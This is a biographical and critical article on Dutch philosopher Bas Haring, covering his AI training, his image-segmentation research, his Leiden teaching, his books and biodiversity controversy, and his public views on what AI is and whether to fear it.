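# Bas Haring: his career and his public writing on artificial intelligence

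## From artificial intelligence student to Leiden professor

Bas Haring (born 1968) is a Dutch popular philosopher, author and broadcaster who trained in artificial intelligence (AI) and holds the chair in public understanding of science at Leiden University. The Dutch public knows him best for *Kaas en de evolutietheorie* (*Cheese and the Theory of Evolution*), a prize-winning 2001 children's book, and for his columns, lectures and television programmes. He earned the title of "most clear Dutch scientist" in 2016, according to his profile on the online teaching platform Coursera.

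### Studies in Utrecht

Haring first studied physics and in 1988 passed the propaedeutic examination, which closes the first year of a Dutch degree, according to *Bas Haring*, a short biography from Holst Centre, a research centre in Eindhoven. He then earned a degree in cognitive artificial intelligence at Utrecht University in 1992 and a doctorate in computer science there in 1997. The biography's English text uses "doctoral degree" for the 1992 qualification, a literal translation of *doctoraal*, the old Dutch degree roughly equal to a master's, so Haring has only one doctorate.

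Utrecht was the first Dutch university to set up an undergraduate programme in cognitive AI, according to Utrecht University's *'We were seen as programmers rather than proper researchers'*, a profile of one of its AI professors. An academic who helped to build another AI programme recalled in an interview with the ILLC, the University of Amsterdam's institute for logic, language and computation, that Utrecht's involved a lot of philosophy and aimed at computer models of cognitive processes. Anyone who wants to model thinking on a computer first has to say what thinking consists of, and in the 1980s philosophers and logicians had more to offer on that than most engineers did.

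The subject was therefore part of the philosophy department when Haring began studying it in 1988, which is why people began to call him a philosopher, as he told the journalist Judith Witte (2023), in *Bas Haring*. He gave the same explanation to the Dutch research organisation TNO in *Bas Haring on AI, science and philosophy* (2022), adding that he feels more like a "folk philosopher". The Dutch word is *volksfilosoof*, which Coursera's profile translates as "people's philosopher" and describes as a slightly sly title. Haring is proud of it. His degrees are in AI and computer science, so the label comes from where Utrecht housed his subject and from the books he wrote later, not from a career in academic philosophy.

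### Teaching a network to divide an image

The research Haring published as a doctoral student was about images. He wrote *A Multiscale Approach to Image Segmentation Using Kohonen Networks* (1993) with Max Viergever, who worked on medical imaging in Utrecht, and the computer scientist Joost Kok. It appeared both as a Utrecht technical report and in the proceedings of a medical imaging conference. A journal version, *Kohonen Networks for Multiscale Image Segmentation* (1994), has almost the same abstract.

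Image segmentation means dividing an image into meaningful regions by giving each pixel a class. In a medical scan, the classes might be bone, fluid and soft tissue. Brightness alone is a poor guide to a pixel's class, because different tissues can be equally grey and a single pixel carries no information about the shape it belongs to. Haring and his co-authors therefore described each pixel in much more detail and used a network to find the typical descriptions.

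The description is a list of numbers. The usual way to get it is to blur the image by increasing amounts. Heavier blurring removes more of the fine detail until only the broad shapes remain, so each degree of blur gives a view at a different scale. At every scale, the program measures how the brightness changes around the pixel. First-order features measure how steeply it rises or falls, which is useful for finding edges. Second-order features measure how that slope changes, which helps to pick out ridges and blobs. The features are also geometrically invariant, meaning that they stay the same if someone rotates the image. Three features at four scales would give each pixel twelve numbers, which can be thought of as the coordinates of a point in a twelve-dimensional space.

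These lists, taken from one training image, then go into a Kohonen network, a type of neural network that the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen devised. The network holds a set of prototypes, each of them a list as long as a pixel's. For every pixel that comes in, the program finds the nearest prototype and moves it part of the way towards the pixel. (The prototypes also have neighbours on a grid, and in a full Kohonen network the winner's neighbours move a little too.) The rule for the winner is:

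new prototype = old prototype + learning rate × (pixel − old prototype)

One update can be done by hand, using illustrative numbers that do not come from the papers. Suppose a pixel has only two features, with values (0.8, 0.3), and there are two prototypes, A at (0.6, 0.5) and B at (0.2, 0.1). The learning rate is 0.5, and the example ignores neighbours.

- The pixel differs from A by (0.2, −0.2), so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.
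- It differs from B by (0.6, 0.2), so the squared distance is 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.
- A is nearer and wins. Half of (0.2, −0.2) is (0.1, −0.1), so A moves to (0.7, 0.4). B stays where it is.

A is now half as far from the pixel as before. After many such steps, with pixels from all over the image, the prototypes settle in the parts of the space where pixels are common. So far, nobody has specified what any prototype stands for.

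That information comes from an existing segmentation of the training image, for instance one that a specialist drew by hand. If the specialist marked most of the pixels nearest to A as bone, A can get the label "bone", and B might get the label "soft tissue" in the same way. The program can then segment a new image without help. It computes each pixel's feature list, compares it with all the prototypes and gives the pixel the label of the nearest one. A new pixel at (0.3, 0.2) has a squared distance of 0.20 from A's new position and 0.02 from B, so it gets the label "soft tissue".

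Haring and his co-authors stated that the method requires the new image to be similar to the training image. A scan from another machine could put the same tissue at a different point in the feature space, where the nearest prototype would have the wrong label. The basic rule also cannot mark a pixel as uncertain, because it gives every pixel the label of its nearest prototype, however far away that prototype is. The three researchers evaluated how much it helps to use several scales and what first-order and second-order features each contribute.

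Haring's dissertation, *Adaptive Image Segmentation*, followed in 1997. Segmentation was a busy subject in Utrecht at the time, and two other doctoral candidates there, Koster and Vincken, had each finished a thesis on multiscale segmentation in 1995. The title of Haring's thesis names the same problem as the two papers, but the thesis may have used different methods. "Adaptive" fits many methods besides Kohonen networks, and Haring remembers using at least one other technique in those years. He told TNO that he began to simulate evolution on the computer while working on his doctorate. Such programs produce many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the better ones, vary them and repeat. Typing it out made him realise that evolution is "an incredibly simple algorithm" that solves problems without any intention behind it. He did not connect these simulations to the dissertation, but they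 led directly to the children's book.

### Media Technology

By the time that book came out, Haring was at Leiden, working on Media Technology, a master's programme in which students do creative research with technology. It has run since 2001, according to Leiden University's *Media Technology MSc Program*. Haring's staff page, Leiden University's *Bas Haring*, lists him as its founder and mentions no co-founder. Leiden University's *Media Technology MSc*, an entry in the study guide, describes the programme as a joint initiative of the Leiden Institute of Advanced Computer Science (LIACS) and the Academy for Creative and Performing Arts in The Hague. LIACS's *Haring, prof.dr. S*, a record of his teaching, includes a 2002 thesis on randomly generated pictures as an aid to creativity, which he supervised with his old co-author Kok.

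Students on the programme think up their own scientific question and make something to answer it. The idea is that making things can itself produce scientific insight, whereas an ordinary science degree would treat building a device as preparation for the research. The theses Haring has supervised show how much freedom this allows. One student studied the odds and ends that collect in the trays where people leave their keys. Another made *Tindergration*, a playful way to study for the Dutch civic integration exam. A third, co-supervised by Slabbekoorn, tried to attract fish with manipulated sound in a project called *DJing for fish*. Haring has also supervised at least three doctoral theses at Leiden, one on controlling musical sound through fingertip touch, one on augmented reality and one on creativity.

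Haring still headed the programme in 2015, when the university newspaper *Mare* named him one of the eleven most influential scientists in Leiden (Leiden University, *Bas Haring among the eleven most influential Leiden scientists*, 2015). The programme has since changed its name to Creative Intelligence & Technology, with a slightly different curriculum from September 2025. Leiden University's *Creative Intelligence & Technology* describes a broad interest in artificial, human and non-human intelligence. This brings the programme closer to artificial intelligence, the subject of Haring's degree, though it still emphasises playful, student-directed research.

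### The chair

Haring became a professor several years after the master's programme. According to Holst Centre, he was appointed in October 2006 on behalf of the Leiden University Fund, a foundation that supports the university. Other accounts say that he has held the chair since 2007. The October date is the better guess because it is more exact and comes with the name of the fund. Both dates would fit if he was appointed in the autumn and formally started in the new year, but that is speculation.

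A professor of this type is a *bijzonder hoogleraar*, or endowed professor, which some English biographies translate as "extraordinary professor". According to Leiden University's *Lijst extern gefinancierde leerstoelen* (2026), a list of its externally funded chairs, an outside party appoints the professor, who has no employment contract with the university. A board with members from both the outside party and the university supervises the work. The university's executive board appoints an ordinary professor (*gewoon hoogleraar*), who has a contract with the university. The list also includes ordinary chairs that foundations and ministries help to pay for, so outside funding does not distinguish the two types.

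It is less clear whether Haring is still an endowed professor. He described himself as one in 2018, under his column *Communicatie* (2018) in the magazine of a Dutch speakers' agency. His Leiden staff page now lists him simply as "Professor", with a post at LIACS in the Faculty of Science and the same chair as before. The university's list of March 2026 does not include that chair, and his name is also missing from Leiden University Fund's *Professors*, where several colleagues appear as professors "by special appointment". The chair has probably become an ordinary one since 2018, but a missing entry is weak evidence, and the university's list also leaves out a chair in South East Asian botany that the Fund counts among its own. Haring is still teaching in any case. LIACS lists him for two courses in 2026–2027, one on AI and ethics for bachelor's students and one called Tangible and Playful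 Research, which he teaches with his colleague Lamers on the master's programme he founded.

### What "public understanding of science" means

The chair shares its name with a field that studies and practices ways of helping people outside science understand scientific findings and how science works. Early researchers in the field tended to assume that the public lacked facts and needed to be given them. Most specialists have since abandoned that model. They are now more interested in what people do with scientific knowledge, and they prefer the term "public engagement", in which scientists also listen to the public.

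Leiden has one professor who leans towards studying science communication and another who leans towards practising it. Ionica Smeets, a mathematician and columnist, was a postdoctoral researcher in public understanding of science at Leiden before the university made her professor of science communication in 2015. In her inaugural lecture, *Enige beschouwingen over de waarde der wetenschapscommunicatie* (2017), she distinguished between doing science communication and researching it, and said that research was her group's main task. She described an experiment in which researchers change the wording of press releases at random and then track how newspapers report them.

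Haring focuses on practice. "I'm an explainer," he told Witte, and he would rather be called a "professor of understanding" because, in his view, people hold strong opinions about evolution, and now about AI, without knowing clearly what these are. He wants them to understand first and form an opinion afterwards. At Leiden he has taught students to explain science through images and stories, and he experiments with posters, games and films to do the same.

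Understanding in this sense requires more than agreement, as a story from Smeets's lecture shows. She had written a newspaper column about the three-door problem. A quiz contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that he knows to be a losing one, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. Switching doubles the chance of winning, from one in three to two in three. Many readers wrote in angrily to say this was nonsense. One man spent evenings at the kitchen table playing the game with his wife, using cups and coins, and found that switching did win more often. He wrote to Smeets that he still understood nothing of it but now believed her. Smeets was delighted with the letter, but for a professor of understanding the man would be only halfway there, because he accepted the result without understanding it.

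Haring helps an audience understand an answer by hiding that he already knows it. In *Communicatie* he explains that he opens a lecture with a question and repeats it until the audience is wondering about it too. He then tries the obvious answer, which is wrong, hesitantly rejects it, and moves on to a second and a third, sometimes going back to correct himself. When he finally reaches the right answer, his listeners feel that they have just thought of it themselves. He admits that this is a way to make an audience draw the conclusion he wants, and says he knows it works from experience, not research. The method is a little at odds with the wish that people should form their own opinions. Listeners who have heard him reject the wrong answers may well understand the right one, but they may also just have followed a skilled speaker. Which of these happens depends a good deal on whether he gave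 the rejected answers a fair hearing.

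## Books, columns and broadcasting

Haring began his work as a public explainer with a children's book, *Kaas en de evolutietheorie* (2001). It explains evolution, and the different views people take of it, to readers of about twelve and up, according to Bibliotheek.nl's entry for the book in the Dutch library catalogue. In 2002 it won the Gouden Uil (Golden Owl) for children's literature and the Eureka! prize for popular science, according to Holst Centre's biography of him. By 2011 the book was in its 23rd printing, and it has been translated into ten languages.

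He later recorded an audio lecture on the same subject. It opens with three ingredients, which BookBeat's *Een hoorcollege over de mechanismen van de evolutie* lists as variation, inheritance and pressure. For example, rabbits in a litter differ slightly, they take after their parents, and foxes and hunger kill many of them before they breed. If fast rabbits escape more often, the next generation will contain more fast rabbits, without anyone planning it. Each ingredient is easy to accept separately, and together they make up most of the theory.

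### The later books

Most of Haring's later books start from an everyday question. In *De ijzeren wil* (*The Iron Will*, 2003), he returned to the subject of his degree and compared people with rabbits and computers. *Voor een echt succesvol leven* (2007) asks what would make a life truly successful. It sold more than 40,000 copies, according to a blurb on the e-book service Nextory, and came out in Britain in 2008 as *For a Successful Life*. *Plastic panda's* (2011) asks whether it matters that species die out. *Waarom cola duurder is dan melk* (2016) asks why cola costs more than milk and goes on to discuss the principles of economics. More recently, he returned to AI with *Kunstmatige intelligentie is niet eng* (*Artificial Intelligence Is Not Scary*).

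Two other books are about explanation. With his Leiden colleague Smeets, Haring compiled the anthology *Vallende kwartjes* (2010), named after the Dutch expression for the penny dropping. *Hoe leg ik dit uit?* (*How Do I Explain This?*, Amsterdam University Press) is for people who want to communicate science and have to choose between a story, a game, a video and an infographic. In it, Haring advises them to look at the structure of the knowledge first and then pick a form that suits it. He also asks why a still picture so often works better than a film. One likely reason is that a film fixes the order and the pace, while someone looking at a diagram can go back and forth between the parts until they see how they fit together.

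Sometimes the most important step in Haring's explanations is a definition. When Next Nature (2017), a Dutch network concerned with nature and technology, interviewed him about robots and jobs, he began by defining work as time that a person spends for somebody else's purposes. The question then became whether people would run out of things to do for one another, and he thought they plainly would not. His definition quickly clarifies a muddled question, but it already contains much of the answer. The conclusion might be less reassuring if work were defined as whatever an employer will pay for.

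### Columns, television and audio

Haring wrote columns for the careers magazine *Intermediair* and later for the national newspaper *de Volkskrant*. On television he presented *Stof* and *Haring*, programmes about philosophical questions, for the educational broadcaster RVU in 2004 and 2006. He also presented an episode of the documentary series *Tegenlicht* about work, titled "And we work happily ever after" in Holst Centre's biography. According to the speakers' agency Sprekershuys, he commented on the stories in *Altijd Wat*, a programme of the broadcaster NCRV. As a guest in VPRO's *Filosoof Bas Haring*, he talked about swearing, stupid behaviour and intelligence, the last with archive footage of the footballer Johan Cruijff.

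Haring had a small part on the panel of *Proefkonijnen* (*Guinea Pigs*), which he recorded in a few weekends. When people at his lectures stare at him and wonder where they have seen him before, they usually know him from this show. In his article *De wereld is zo ingewikkeld niet* (Speakers Academy Magazine, 2016), he admits that it used to embarrass him a little. The broadcaster BNN called the programme scientific, but scantily dressed women walked through the shot, and he wondered what people at Leiden would think of a professor who took part.

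Four seasons later Haring had decided that the programme really was scientific. The presenters, Dennis and Valerio, asked their own questions and tried to answer them without going to an expert. To find out whether a man can feel how painful childbirth is, they strapped devices to their stomachs that made the muscles contract with small electric shocks. Neither Haring nor the presenters knew whether this resembled labour, but he admired their attitude, and in 2014 he published *Doe dit vooral thuis* (roughly, *Do Try This at Home*), which encourages readers to investigate things for themselves. The childbirth test also shows the limits of this approach, because the presenters could learn little about childbirth without a comparison by someone who had experienced both labour and the shocks.

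His audio lectures cover evolution, consciousness and the economics of daily life. On stage he uses no slides and only occasionally shows a short video. According to Speakers Academy, he won the Duidelijketaalprijs, a prize for clear language, in 2016 for explaining scientific subjects to a general audience. His title of clearest Dutch scientist comes from this award.

### Is losing species a disaster?

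In *Plastic panda's*, subtitled *Over het opheffen van de natuur* (*On Abolishing Nature*), Haring compares animal species with brands of sports shoes and says that it is a shame when one disappears, but not a disaster. According to *Is species extinction bad?*, an article in Wageningen University's magazine *Resource*, he argued that people protect species out of a moral reflex and imagined a future Earth that resembles a park. The ecologist Louise Vet said that his line of thought sent chills down her spine. Jozef Keulartz, a philosopher who debated with him in Wageningen, complained of "dreadful comparisons" and said that Haring played down how fast species are now dying out.

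Haring made the case more soberly in an interview with Mare in 2019. A United Nations report had just estimated that one million of the world's roughly eight million species were at risk of extinction. He did not particularly object to the call for urgent action, but he complained that biologists, who naturally love biodiversity, mix this love into their findings, and that lay people cannot tell the two apart. One worried mother had asked him whether she should start stocking up on food. His short book *Why Biodiversity Loss Is Not a Disaster* followed in December 2020. According to Leiden University Press, it argues that the loss is a pity but that no collapse of nature is looming.

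The argument begins with ecosystem services, the useful things nature does for people, such as cleaning water, pollinating crops and holding soil in place. Haring denies that these depend simply on the number of species. He told Mare that the Dutch dunes have extremely few species but stay where they are because marram grass holds the sand. If one species can provide a service, losing some of the others need not end it.

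This is true of the dunes, but one service in one place is not enough to support a claim about nature in general. In *Houdini-humanisme* (2012), a long attack on *Plastic panda's*, the philosopher Robrecht Vanderbeeken accused Haring of generalizing in this way. The book's examples show at most that diversity does not always make an ecosystem more stable or productive. They do not show that it usually fails to. By Haring's own standard, things are valuable if they are useful for something, so a single case where diversity helps would give it some value. One of the examples came from experiments in which plots with a few strong, fast-growing grasses outgrew more varied ones. Vanderbeeken replied that the researchers needed a wide range of grasses to pick the winners from. His criticism is weaker against the 2019 version, where Haring says only that the relation is not simple. But that claim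 supports only the conclusion that some losses will do no harm, and nobody has yet shown that most are harmless.

It is also hard to know which species matter. In *Commentaar op de serie over biodiversiteit*, a letter to a Dutch beekeeping magazine, Van der Ven (2022) objected to two contributors who had relied on Haring's claim that species with a tiny role in an ecosystem are dispensable. He quoted the biologist Dave Goulson, who says that we understand too few of the interactions between species to tell which insects we need. Goulson borrows a comparison from another biologist, Paul Ehrlich, in which someone removes the bolts from an aeroplane wing one at a time. Nothing happens for a while, but eventually the wing breaks off. The two contributors answered that some bolts are dispensable in this comparison too. They are right, but because nobody knows which bolt's removal will break the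 wing, a passenger would still want the removals to stop.

Haring rejects the comparison with a machine altogether, and much of the dispute depends on whether he is right. Liesje Mommer and seven other Wageningen researchers gave a very different account in the biology magazine Bionieuws (2019), defending the United Nations report without mentioning Haring. As biodiversity declines, they wrote, ecosystems become less productive and recover less well from shocks, and the climate warms faster. They also pointed to early trials in which the right mixture of crops gave the same harvest or a larger one with far less pesticide and fertiliser. If they are right about recovery, a healthy dune held together by one grass is weak evidence, because it does not show what would happen if a disease attacked the grass and no other plant was there to take over.

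Haring also argues that research counts the benefits of biodiversity and ignores its costs. He told Mare that doctors who test a new medicine look carefully for side effects, whereas "not a single study" of biodiversity considers the drawbacks. In his view, the useful medicines that the rainforest has supplied do not outweigh the diseases that come out of it. He added that restoring the Amazon forest would take up land that could produce food.

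This claim about the research goes too far. By then, ecologists had been writing about such harms for about a decade, calling them "ecosystem disservices". The example of disease is not straightforward either, because people often catch these diseases in the forest, and clearing it sends more people there. The point about food is stronger, because land that goes back to forest produces no soya or cattle, and somebody has to bear that loss, whatever the benefits are.

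Mare's interviewer objected that the forest might still contain many useful undiscovered substances. Haring granted this, but described it as a choice between a treasure that may turn up one day and food that is certain now. He added that chemists can make more and more of these substances artificially. However, they usually have to find a substance before they can copy it, and they can no longer discover one in an extinct species. Ferrante (2022), in *Bas Haring: Why biodiversity loss is not a disaster*, a review in the journal *Community Ecology*, reminds readers that extinction is irreversible. A country that protects too much forest can clear some of it later, but it cannot bring back a lost species.

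From these premises Haring concludes that the call to protect biodiversity rests partly on a value judgement. He imagines a study which finds that soil erosion is a few per cent lower where there are twice as many species. The researchers conclude that we must protect biodiversity, but their measurements cannot settle whether the reduction in erosion is worth what it costs. The "must" comes from how much they value diversity, and Haring wants them to say so openly. He does not mind if they think that species are valuable in themselves, but scientists have no special authority on this question, so they have to hope that other people agree and are willing to pay more for food.

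Haring takes the reasons for protecting species one by one and finds that none of them covers every species. Ferrante also objected to this part of the argument, answering that biodiversity does not need one universal justification, since several partial ones can support it together. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the case for biodiversity fails because each reason has gaps. Ferrante was less convincing on who should judge. He suggested that a biologist who sees no harm in losing an art collection may reveal more about her own judgement than about the art. Experts do know better what a collection contains and what would be lost with it, but Haring's argument is stronger on the separate question of how much everyone else should give up to keep it.

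In *Natuur is waard wat de gek ervoor geeft*, a column that sides with Haring, the science journalist Arnout Jaspers (2024) points out that too few wild bonobos are left to have much effect on the forest and that hardly any tourists can reach them. Measured by the services they provide, they are worth roughly nothing. People protect them anyway, and Jaspers thinks anyone can see why. As Haring says, their reason is a value, which does not make it a worse reason.

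Haring, too, needs to be open about his criteria, because "not a disaster" is as much a verdict as "crisis" is, and readers need to know what he would count as a disaster. He seems to accept this. He planned an interactive digital work to accompany the essay, with dialogues, one of which would ask people when they would say that an ecosystem had collapsed. Funding was hard to find because he did not want backers who stood to profit from his argument, and conservation groups did not want to promote it.

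Haring was less open-minded about intrinsic value in *Plastic panda's*. He asked readers to imagine a world without people, argued that Rembrandt's *Night Watch* would be worth nothing there, and inferred that species would be worth nothing either. Vanderbeeken objected that the inference fails because a painting exists for people to look at and a beetle does not. The thought experiment probably cannot resolve the disagreement, since anyone who believes that beetles have a value of their own will say that they keep it when the people are gone. Haring treated this serious ethical position as a matter of taste. He replied that such readers sounded like someone who insists that everybody must find *West Side Story* beautiful, and that he does not like musicals.

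Haring told Mare that academics resisted these ideas more than the evangelical broadcaster EO had resisted his book on evolution. He took their anger as a sign that values were involved, because physicists would only shrug if he announced a perpetual motion machine. He may be right, but no policy depends on perpetual motion, and scientists also get angry when they think a well-known professor is misleading the public about something urgent. Jaspers writes that little has been heard from Haring in the Dutch debate since 2019, and suspects that he published the 2020 book in English to be safe. Leiden University Press printed the book with a comment by Kenneth Thompson, an emeritus academic at the University of Sheffield. Thompson expected many readers to keep believing that biodiversity loss is a disaster, but to think a bit more about why they believe it.

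## What AI is, what it understands and whether to fear it

Haring's ideas about AI start from the evolution programs he wrote as a doctoral student. They convinced him that something can look clever with no intelligence behind it.

### Solving problems without a purpose

A typical program of this kind might look for a short route for a van that has to visit ten addresses. There are 3,628,800 possible orders. The program makes 100 of them at random and measures each route. It throws away the longer half, copies the shorter half, swaps two addresses in every copy and measures again. After 200 rounds it has tried about 10,000 orders, less than 0.3 per cent of the total. By then it will often have found a good route, though not necessarily the best one, without containing any instructions for how to plan a route.

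Haring told TNO that evolution exposes a flaw in human thinking, the assumption that there is an intention behind everything we see. He also stresses how stupid evolution is, and according to BookBeat, one chapter of his audio lectures is about the fact that evolution cannot think. The van program has the same weakness, since it can get stuck on a route that no single swap improves, even if two swaps together would make it shorter.

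The simulation still has some purpose built into it. A programmer wanted short routes and wrote the rule that measures them, whereas in nature nobody measures the results, and the animals that leave more offspring simply become more numerous. The simulation therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the one Haring draws. It shows that once a person has chosen a problem, an automatic procedure can find a solution that nobody designed. This is still useful for understanding AI, because developers also choose a goal, let a training procedure search for ways to reach it, and often cannot predict what it will find.

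### People, rabbits and computers

In *De ijzeren wil* (2003) Haring asked whether people have something extra that rabbits and computers lack. He borrowed a good deal from evolutionary biology, but according to Holst Centre he said he was "looking for mechanisms", not biological explanations. He explored the question further in lectures on consciousness that he recorded in Utrecht in 2009, which Home Academy's *Bijlage bij het hoorcollege Het bewustzijn* (2022) summarises.

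He suggested there that consciousness might be an illusion, something immaterial (as Descartes thought), a module somewhere in the brain, an unknown natural phenomenon, or a result of how the brain is organised. He spent the most time on the last possibility. The brain consists of billions of roughly similar cells that switch one another on and off, and there is no spot where everything comes together. Consciousness may arise from these cells through emergence, much as anthills arise from thousands of ants that each do simple things.

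If thinking depends on how a brain is organised, its material matters less, and Haring thought the material of human brains was nothing very special. He pointed out that people readily agree that aeroplanes really fly and chess computers really play chess. He asked why a chess computer could not also think about its moves, or even know something about itself. He also thought a dog must be aware of its own body, because otherwise its tail would keep startling it, but that without language it probably thinks and reflects much less than a person does.

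The aeroplane comparison is weaker than it looks, because anyone can observe whether something flies, while consciousness depends on whether there is any inner experience. The philosopher John Searle, who is on the reading list for the lectures, has long argued that simulating a mind does not create one, just as simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet. Appealing to emergence does not solve the problem, because biologists can trace roughly how the behaviour of ants produces an anthill, but nobody can yet trace how brain cells produce experience.

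Haring left open whether a conscious computer would ever exist, and asked what use anyone would have for one. This is an odd doubt for someone who explains evolution, because consciousness arose in animals without anyone intending it.

He has also used the comparison to draw conclusions about people. He told TNO that IBM's Watson program had produced delicious recipes that no chef would have thought of, and that the main lesson was that humans do not come up with very many ideas. Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist in Nijmegen, objects to this sort of inference. She writes in *Denken is meer dan we denken* (van Rooij, 2025) that people who think AI systems reflect something deep about human thought end up with a distorted and impoverished picture of themselves. The recipes, if anything, support her. By Haring's account, the machine supplied possibilities and people selected the interesting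 ones, and knowing which unusual dishes are worth cooking is surely a large part of a chef's creativity.

### Circuits and predictive text

In *Kunstmatige intelligentie is niet eng* (October 2022), Haring builds up a computer from simple electronic circuits so that it becomes "a bit less magical". Two switches in a row let current through only if both are on, which gives "and". Two side by side let it through if either is on, which gives "or". With a few more parts, the circuits can add two binary digits. One circuit gives a 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and another gives a 1 if both are, so 1 + 1 comes out as 10, the binary for two. Multiplication takes more of these circuits, and a neural network consists largely of multiplications and additions.

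ChatGPT appeared a month after the book. When Witte asked in 2023 whether it had changed his mind, Haring said he had already covered it, because it was essentially the predictive text on a phone. If he types "Honey, I'm on my way to", the phone will probably offer "home". ChatGPT does a bigger calculation with far more data, he said, and "that's all there is to it."

This is a fair description of the first stage of training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every fragment of a word), and training adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. It usually does this by reducing a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that word's probability. If the next word is "home" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At 0.9, it is about 0.11. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

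What happens inside the model need not be as simple as the task of predicting text. To predict reliably that 1776 follows "37 × 48 =", a system that has not memorised the answer must work it out in some way. Haring would readily accept the same point about evolution, in which a rule as simple as "what survives gets copied" has produced eyes and brains.

The comparison also leaves out the later stages of training, which have become much more important since 2023. People or other models rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make higher-rated answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, the model makes many attempts and training reinforces whatever led to the successful ones. The model still produces text one fragment at a time, but the probability of each fragment now depends on what was rewarded in training as well as on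 what people tend to write.

Developers then connect the model to software that carries out its commands and feeds back the results. This makes it an agent that can edit files, run programs and use websites. A phone user can quickly delete a silly suggestion, but an agent may execute a bad command before anybody reads it. The description "predictive text" is therefore a good answer to someone who thinks there is a mind inside the machine, but it gives a poor idea of what the machine can do.

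### Understanding a glass of water

Haring does not think that a computer will understand things as people do. His understanding of water, for example, comes from sensations such as feeling it flow through his mouth when he drinks. A computer has far fewer such sensations, so a robot "will always understand water in a different way", he told TNO. He did not deny that it could have some understanding. *ChatGPT is here to stay* (van der Klok, 2024) reports that Leiden University's guidance for students went further, stating that ChatGPT cannot understand the text it processes.

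Functionalists in the philosophy of mind would reply that understanding depends on what a state does, not on what it is made of or how it feels. On this view, somebody understands water if they can work out that it can burst a pipe when it freezes, that a thirsty hiker needs it and that it will not put out burning oil. A system that got all of this right, including in cases new to it, would understand water even if it had no mouth. People also understand many things they have never sensed, such as radio waves. Haring leaned this way in his 2009 lectures, where he argued that the material of the brain is not what makes it special.

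Haring could answer that thirst and drinking are part of the role water plays in human life, so a system without them lacks part of that role. A functionalist can accept this, but it is a much stronger objection to a program that has only processed text than to a robot with sensors and a body to keep cool. "Always" is the hardest word to defend in Haring's claim. The weaker claim, that most present systems know water less directly than a child does, seems right.

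More text may not make up the difference. In a July 2026 interview reported in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, Hui argues that larger datasets do not automatically produce machines that know more. He refers to Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", about a man who remembers every leaf he has seen and can hardly form a general idea. The story is a good warning against confusing storage with thought, but it is incomplete as an argument about language models, because training forces them to compress what they take in, and they do generalise to questions that are not in the data.

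By 2025 Haring was describing AI's shortcomings differently, without reference to bodies. After an experiment in which AI supervised a student's thesis, he wrote in *First student fully supervised by AI* that it could not yet reflect critically enough on academic work, because its knowledge was too superficial "(at the moment)" and it lacked wisdom. The words in brackets suggest that he expected the problem to shrink.

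### Patterns, theories and causes

In 2022 Haring was firmer about the limits of AI in science. He told TNO that AI is very good at finding patterns in data and might have discovered the relationship in the theory of gravity faster than people did, but that it would not have discovered "the story behind it". Such systems, he said, cannot discover theories or formulate causal relationships.

The history of astronomy shows what he means. Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far away as the earth, so its year should last √(5.2³), or about 11.9 earth years, which it does. A simple program could find this rule in a table of planets. Newton supplied a reason. If the sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance, then for a circular orbit

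GM/r² = v²/r, and because v = 2πr/T, T² = (4π²/GM) r³

where r is the distance, T the length of the year, v the planet's speed, M the mass of the sun and G a constant. Kepler's rule follows from the law, and so do the tides and the fall of an apple. But the border between pattern and story is not very sharp. Newton declined to say what caused gravity, and some of his contemporaries complained that he had only described it.

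Two mathematical results from November 2026 cast doubt on Haring's claim. One was a proof, found with AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The other was a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who published the method, wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). Spotting a regularity in a table does not produce such results. Billions of examples that fit the Riemann hypothesis had not proved it, because a proof has to give reasons that cover every case.

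However, a proof shows that a statement follows from certain assumptions, not that one thing causes another. Causal claims are about what would happen if somebody intervened. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand will not bring one. Records of barometer readings and storms may not be enough to establish this, but a single experiment is. The theorems therefore leave open half of what Haring said. That half is doubtful because an AI agent can, in principle, plan an experiment, have it carried out and learn from the outcome, which would give it more evidence than old data alone.

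His remark about the story behind the formula has held up better. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but called this a proxy for the real goal of understanding. In the work on networks, the three researchers had to verify, simplify and clarify what the model produced, which is close to the division of labour Haring saw in Watson's recipes.

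He might not mind being overtaken by AI. Earlier in the same interview he refused to set any limit on how smart AI could get, because "every limit that's specified always becomes obsolete", although he went on to name two limits. In 2025 he recalled that what AI can do now had seemed impossible when he began studying it in 1988, according to Erasmus Magazine's *You're basically stupid if you don't use ChatGPT*.

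### Is it scary?

The title of the children's book is a verdict on whether to fear AI, but Haring has not always wanted to give one. In the same autumn he was guest curator of BrAInpower, an exhibition at Rijksmuseum Boerhaave in Leiden from September 2022 to March 2023. "I'm not going to say if you should be scared or not," he said in Leiden University's *BrAInpower exhibition*. He wanted people to base their opinions about AI on facts. "Not scary" seems to combine this advice with two other claims, that nothing magical has happened and that the harm comes mostly from what people choose to do.

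The advice to understand AI before judging it is sensible, but it does not settle whether to fear AI. Some people become calmer when they learn how AI works, while others who know it very well worry more. One of them is Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and joined Stephen Hawking in a public warning in 2014.

To show that there was no magic, Haring and the museum's curator, Ad Maas, included a computer from 1968 with its cables spilling out, and went back as far as a two-thousand-year-old mechanism for calculating astronomical positions. Haring said computers had gradually become faster, which made more applications possible. New training methods and far more data also mattered, but he is right that there was no miracle. That is not much reason to feel safe, because technology can be dangerous without being magical, as nuclear reactors can, and gradual progress can still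 produce something dangerous.

### Bias, responsibility and power

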